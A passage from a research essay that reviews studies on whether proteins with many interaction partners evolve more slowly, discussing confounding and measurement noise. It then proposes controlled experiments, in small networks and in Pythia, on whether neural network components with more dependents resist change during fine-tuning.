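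Fraser, Wall and Hirsh (2003), in *A simple dependence between protein evolution rate and the number of protein-protein interactions*, replied with a list of 13,925 interactions, where Jordan and colleagues had used fewer than 2,500. For the same two yeasts, they found a correlation of −0.24 between a protein's number of interactions and its evolutionary rate. They then swapped the data to find the source of the disagreement. Fraser's interactions gave a correlation of −0.22 with Jordan's evolutionary rates, but Jordan's interactions gave only −0.01 with Fraser's rates. The result therefore depended on how researchers had counted each protein's interaction partners.

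Bloom and Adami (2003), in *Apparent dependence of protein evolutionary rate on number of interactions*, proposed that this dependence appears because proteins that are abundant in the cell evolve slowly and some methods detect more partners for them. Mass spectrometry studies overproduce one protein and identify what sticks to it, so they tend to find partners that are already common. Two-hybrid studies overproduce both proteins, which removes this bias. The table gives rank correlations for some of the 17 data sets Bloom and Adami examined.

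| Source of the interaction data | Abundance and number of partners | Number of partners and evolutionary rate | The same, with abundance held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hybrid, two studies | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Mass spectrometry, two studies | 0.12 | −0.13 | −0.09 |
| Mass spectrometry, one study, untagged proteins only | 0.30 | −0.28 | −0.18 |
| Genes with similar expression patterns | −0.12 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

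The more a data set favoured abundant proteins, the more slowly well-connected proteins seemed to evolve. In the one data set that favoured scarce proteins, well-connected proteins seemed to evolve faster. Some correlation remained after Bloom and Adami held abundance constant, but they attributed it to imprecise measurements of abundance.

In *Evolutionary rate depends on number of protein-protein interactions independently of gene expression level*, Fraser and Hirsh (2004) objected that the interaction data were much noisier than the abundance data. Two measures of gene expression, which stand in for abundance, correlated at 0.62, while counts of partners from two leading studies correlated at only 0.12. Noise should therefore weaken the apparent effect of partners more than that of abundance. They also pointed out that abundant proteins may really have more partners. In their analysis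 of 555 genes, the correlation between number of partners and evolutionary rate was −0.40, or −0.28 with expression held constant. Bloom and Adami (2004) responded that this analysis used the most biased data set, the one in the third row of the table.

The question remained open even with better data. Batada, Hurst and Tyers (2006), in *Evolutionary and Physiological Importance of Hub Proteins*, used 11,334 interactions from 30 years of small-scale yeast experiments, which have little bias towards abundant proteins. Deleting a protein tended to slow the cells' growth more if the protein had many partners. But among 306 non-essential proteins without duplicates, the number of partners had no detectable relation to evolutionary rate (0.03). If this is right, well-connected proteins have a higher load but are not more resistant to change.

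*Position Matters* (Alvarez-Ponce, Feyertag and Chakraborty, 2017), a study of human proteins, points the other way. It found a correlation of −0.26 across 13,576 proteins, stronger than the −0.19 for gene expression. Well-studied proteins also had more known partners, but holding the number of publications constant only weakened the correlation to −0.19. In a smaller, carefully curated network of signalling proteins, however, the correlation with physical partners was −0.07, and it disappeared with gene expression held constant.

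The type of disturbance may matter too. Deleting a protein is like ablating a component, but most mutations only alter a protein slightly. Mannakee and Gutenkunst (2016), in *Selection on Network Dynamics Drives Differential Rates of Protein Domain Evolution*, simulated small changes to reaction rates in 18 signalling and metabolic networks. The more these changes disturbed the network, the more slowly the part of the protein involved tended to evolve, with an average correlation of −0.23, or −0.13 with six other factors held constant. The effect of deleting a protein on yeast growth was almost uncorrelated with evolutionary rate (−0.02). An experiment on a neural network should therefore measure dependence with small changes as well as ablation.

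The current evidence suggests a real but small association between a protein's number of interaction partners and its conservation, at least in some species. In *Variables Influencing Differences in Sequence Conservation in the Fission Yeast Schizosaccharomyces pombe*, Harnqvist, Grace and Jeffares (2021) found that a protein's position in the interaction network was among the best of 170 predictors of conservation, but no predictor explained more than 1.3 per cent of the variation. All of these studies are observational, so none can show that having more partners causes a protein to change less.

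### What could mislead researchers in a neural network

Several properties of a component could affect both the number of dependents a researcher finds and how much fine-tuning changes it.

| Property | Possible effect on the number of dependents found | Possible effect on drift |
|---|---|---|
| How often it is active | Its effects show up on more texts | The new data are more likely to need its existing function |
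| Weight size | Larger outputs push more connections above the cutoff | The same update is a smaller proportional change, and rounding may discard it |
| Layer | An early component has more components after it | An early component has fewer trainable components before it to change its inputs |
| Gradient size | Gradient-based scores increase with it | Larger gradients usually produce larger updates |
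| Age | Later components have had longer to build on it | The old components that changed easily may already have disappeared |

Age matters in proteins as well. *Protein protein interactions, evolutionary rate, abundance and age* (Saeed and Deane, 2006) found that older proteins have more interactions, regardless of their expression levels. The bias towards well-studied proteins also has a counterpart in neural networks, since researchers have looked much harder for components that depend on well-known ones such as induction heads.

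Some invented numbers illustrate the danger. Suppose that, across a network's components, dependence and drift correlate at −0.40, which looks like good evidence of resistance. But dependence and activity correlate at 0.70, and activity and drift at −0.55. The correlation between *x* and *y* with *z* held constant is

partial correlation = (*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓ𝓏 × *r*ᵧ𝓏) ÷ √((1 − *r*ₓ𝓏²)(1 − *r*ᵧ𝓏²)).

Here the numerator is −0.40 + 0.385 = −0.015 and the denominator is about 0.60, so the result is about −0.03. Nearly all of the apparent resistance is due to activity.

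Suppose the researcher measures activity imprecisely, which shrinks its two correlations by a fifth, to 0.56 and −0.44. The same formula then gives −0.21, so dependence still seems related to resistance after the correction for activity. Bloom and Adami made this argument about abundance. Imprecise measurement of dependence can instead hide a real effect, as Fraser and Hirsh argued.

Holding too many variables constant can also hide a real effect. If dependents make a component resistant by changing the gradients it receives, holding gradient size constant removes the mechanism the researcher is looking for. Randomly assigning the number of dependents avoids all of these problems.

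### A proposed test in small networks

The proposed experiment uses small networks that each perform eight simple tasks. One component, M, compares two symbols and outputs 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Each task that depends on M combines M's output with another symbol specific to that task. One, two, four or eight of the tasks depend on M, depending on the network, and the rest depend on a second component that compares a different pair of symbols.

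The researchers first train M by itself, then put an identical copy into every network and freeze it while the dependents learn. M therefore starts with the same weights, activity, layer and age in every network, and only the number of dependents differs. They fix the wiring so that dependents can get the signal only from M. This matters because Patil and colleagues found that small networks often spread a computation across many units.

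The researchers then unfreeze M and add a new task that requires it to output 1.1 for a match. The new task reads M through a fixed connection, so the network can learn the task only by changing M. They vary two other conditions:

- **The old tasks.** The training data leave them out, include each at full weight, or include them with a fixed combined weight, so that each of eight tasks counts an eighth as much as a single one would.
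- **The dependents.** They are either frozen or free to adapt.

With four numbers of dependents, this makes 24 combinations. Training 20 networks for each would take 480 short runs.

The earlier example with *a* and *b* gives predictions for plain gradient descent, assuming the new task pulls on M as strongly as one old task at full weight. The percentages are how far M eventually moves towards 1.1, and the times are how long M takes to cover 90 per cent of that distance.

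| Old tasks in the data | Dependents | M with one dependent | M with eight dependents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Frozen or free | 100% | 100%, in the same time |
| Each at full weight | Frozen | 50% | 11% |
| Fixed combined weight | Frozen | 50% | 50% |
| Each at full weight | Free | 100% | 100%, in about 4 times as long |
| Fixed combined weight | Free | 100% | 100%, in about 5 times as long |

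The first row must show this result because, without the old tasks, nothing in training depends on M's other connections. Any difference between the networks would mean the researchers had failed to match them. In the second row, M resists because eight tasks outweigh one, which is Wimsatt's mechanism but also close to simple arithmetic.

In the last row, the old tasks have the same combined weight whether there are one or eight. But each of the eight dependents gets only an eighth of the gradient and adapts more slowly, which holds M back for longer. The number of dependents would then affect M's resistance even though the combined weight is fixed. The researchers should repeat this condition with Adam, which should shrink the difference.

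Resistance that increases with the number of dependents would support entrenchment, particularly in the last row. If old-task damage at equal drift increases with the number of dependents but M changes just as quickly, M is sensitive but not resistant. To conclude that there is no effect, the researchers would need a result precise enough to rule out even a small one, such as a 10 per cent increase in training time between one and eight dependents.

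Testing for redundancy requires one more condition, in which a trainable backup also sends the match signal to every dependent. Each dependent adds the two signals, so when M's output rises, the backup's can fall by the same amount. If M changes freely even with eight frozen dependents, training preserves the combined signal rather than M itself.

Fixed wiring makes the cause clear but the networks unrealistic. A second round of experiments should let training determine the connections and use ablation to check how many tasks rely on M. The condition without old tasks becomes a real test in these networks, because the new task may still use some of the same computations.

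### Avoiding a circular measure of dependence

In the small networks with fixed wiring, the researchers know how many dependents M has. In a language model they have to estimate the number, and gradient-based scores can build the answer into the measurement. Let *G* be the gradient of the loss with respect to a component's output. Then

attribution score = change in output × *G*,

update to an incoming weight = −learning rate × input × *G*.

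Doubling *G* doubles both the score and the update. So if researchers calculate the score on the fine-tuning data, components with high scores will tend to change more, regardless of what relies on them.

Scores from the old data can create the opposite problem. The Fisher score, for example, approximates the curvature that limits movement when training keeps the old loss. If weights with high Fisher scores move less, that would support the curvature formula, but it wouldn't show that having many dependents causes the curvature. Persistence is similarly circular if researchers use a feature's survival through training both to identify it as important and to show that important features survive.

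Measuring dependence by intervention is safer. The researcher changes the component's output slightly and counts the later components whose activity changes by more than a set amount. The texts used for this measurement should be separate from those used for fine-tuning and for measuring drift, and the researcher should finalize the counts before fine-tuning begins.

### A proposed test in a public model

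A second proposal applies the same idea to Pythia, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. Researchers would choose pairs of attention heads from the same layer with similar activity, weight size and age, where one head has at least three times as many dependents as the other. They would then add a term to the training loss that pushes each head's output a fixed distance in a random direction, and compare how many steps each head takes to move that far. Half of the runs would continue on Pythia's original training text, and half would use unrelated text.

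Matched pairs can still differ in ways nobody measured. A stronger version changes the number of dependents of a single head. The researchers keep a frozen copy of the head alongside the trainable one and switch some of its dependents to the copy:

input to a switched dependent = residual stream − trainable head's output + frozen copy's output.

The switched dependents still receive the old signal, so changing the trainable head no longer disrupts them directly. The researchers could switch none, a quarter, half or all of the dependents. They would leave the head's direct connection to the final prediction unchanged and check by ablation that little of the head's influence reaches the switched dependents through other components. As a control, they would switch the same number of later components that don't use the head.

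If dependence causes resistance, the head should change faster as more of its dependents switch to the copy, and switching the control components should make little difference. The effect should be strongest on the original text and weak or absent on unrelated text, where the dependents have little effect on the loss.

Researchers could also use the checkpoints to test whether resistance grows as a head gains dependents. They could disturb the same head by the same amount at several points in training, resume training on the original text, and measure how far the head returns. They would have to use the same learning rate each time. Developers usually lower it during training, which would make the head return more slowly at later checkpoints regardless of what depended on it.
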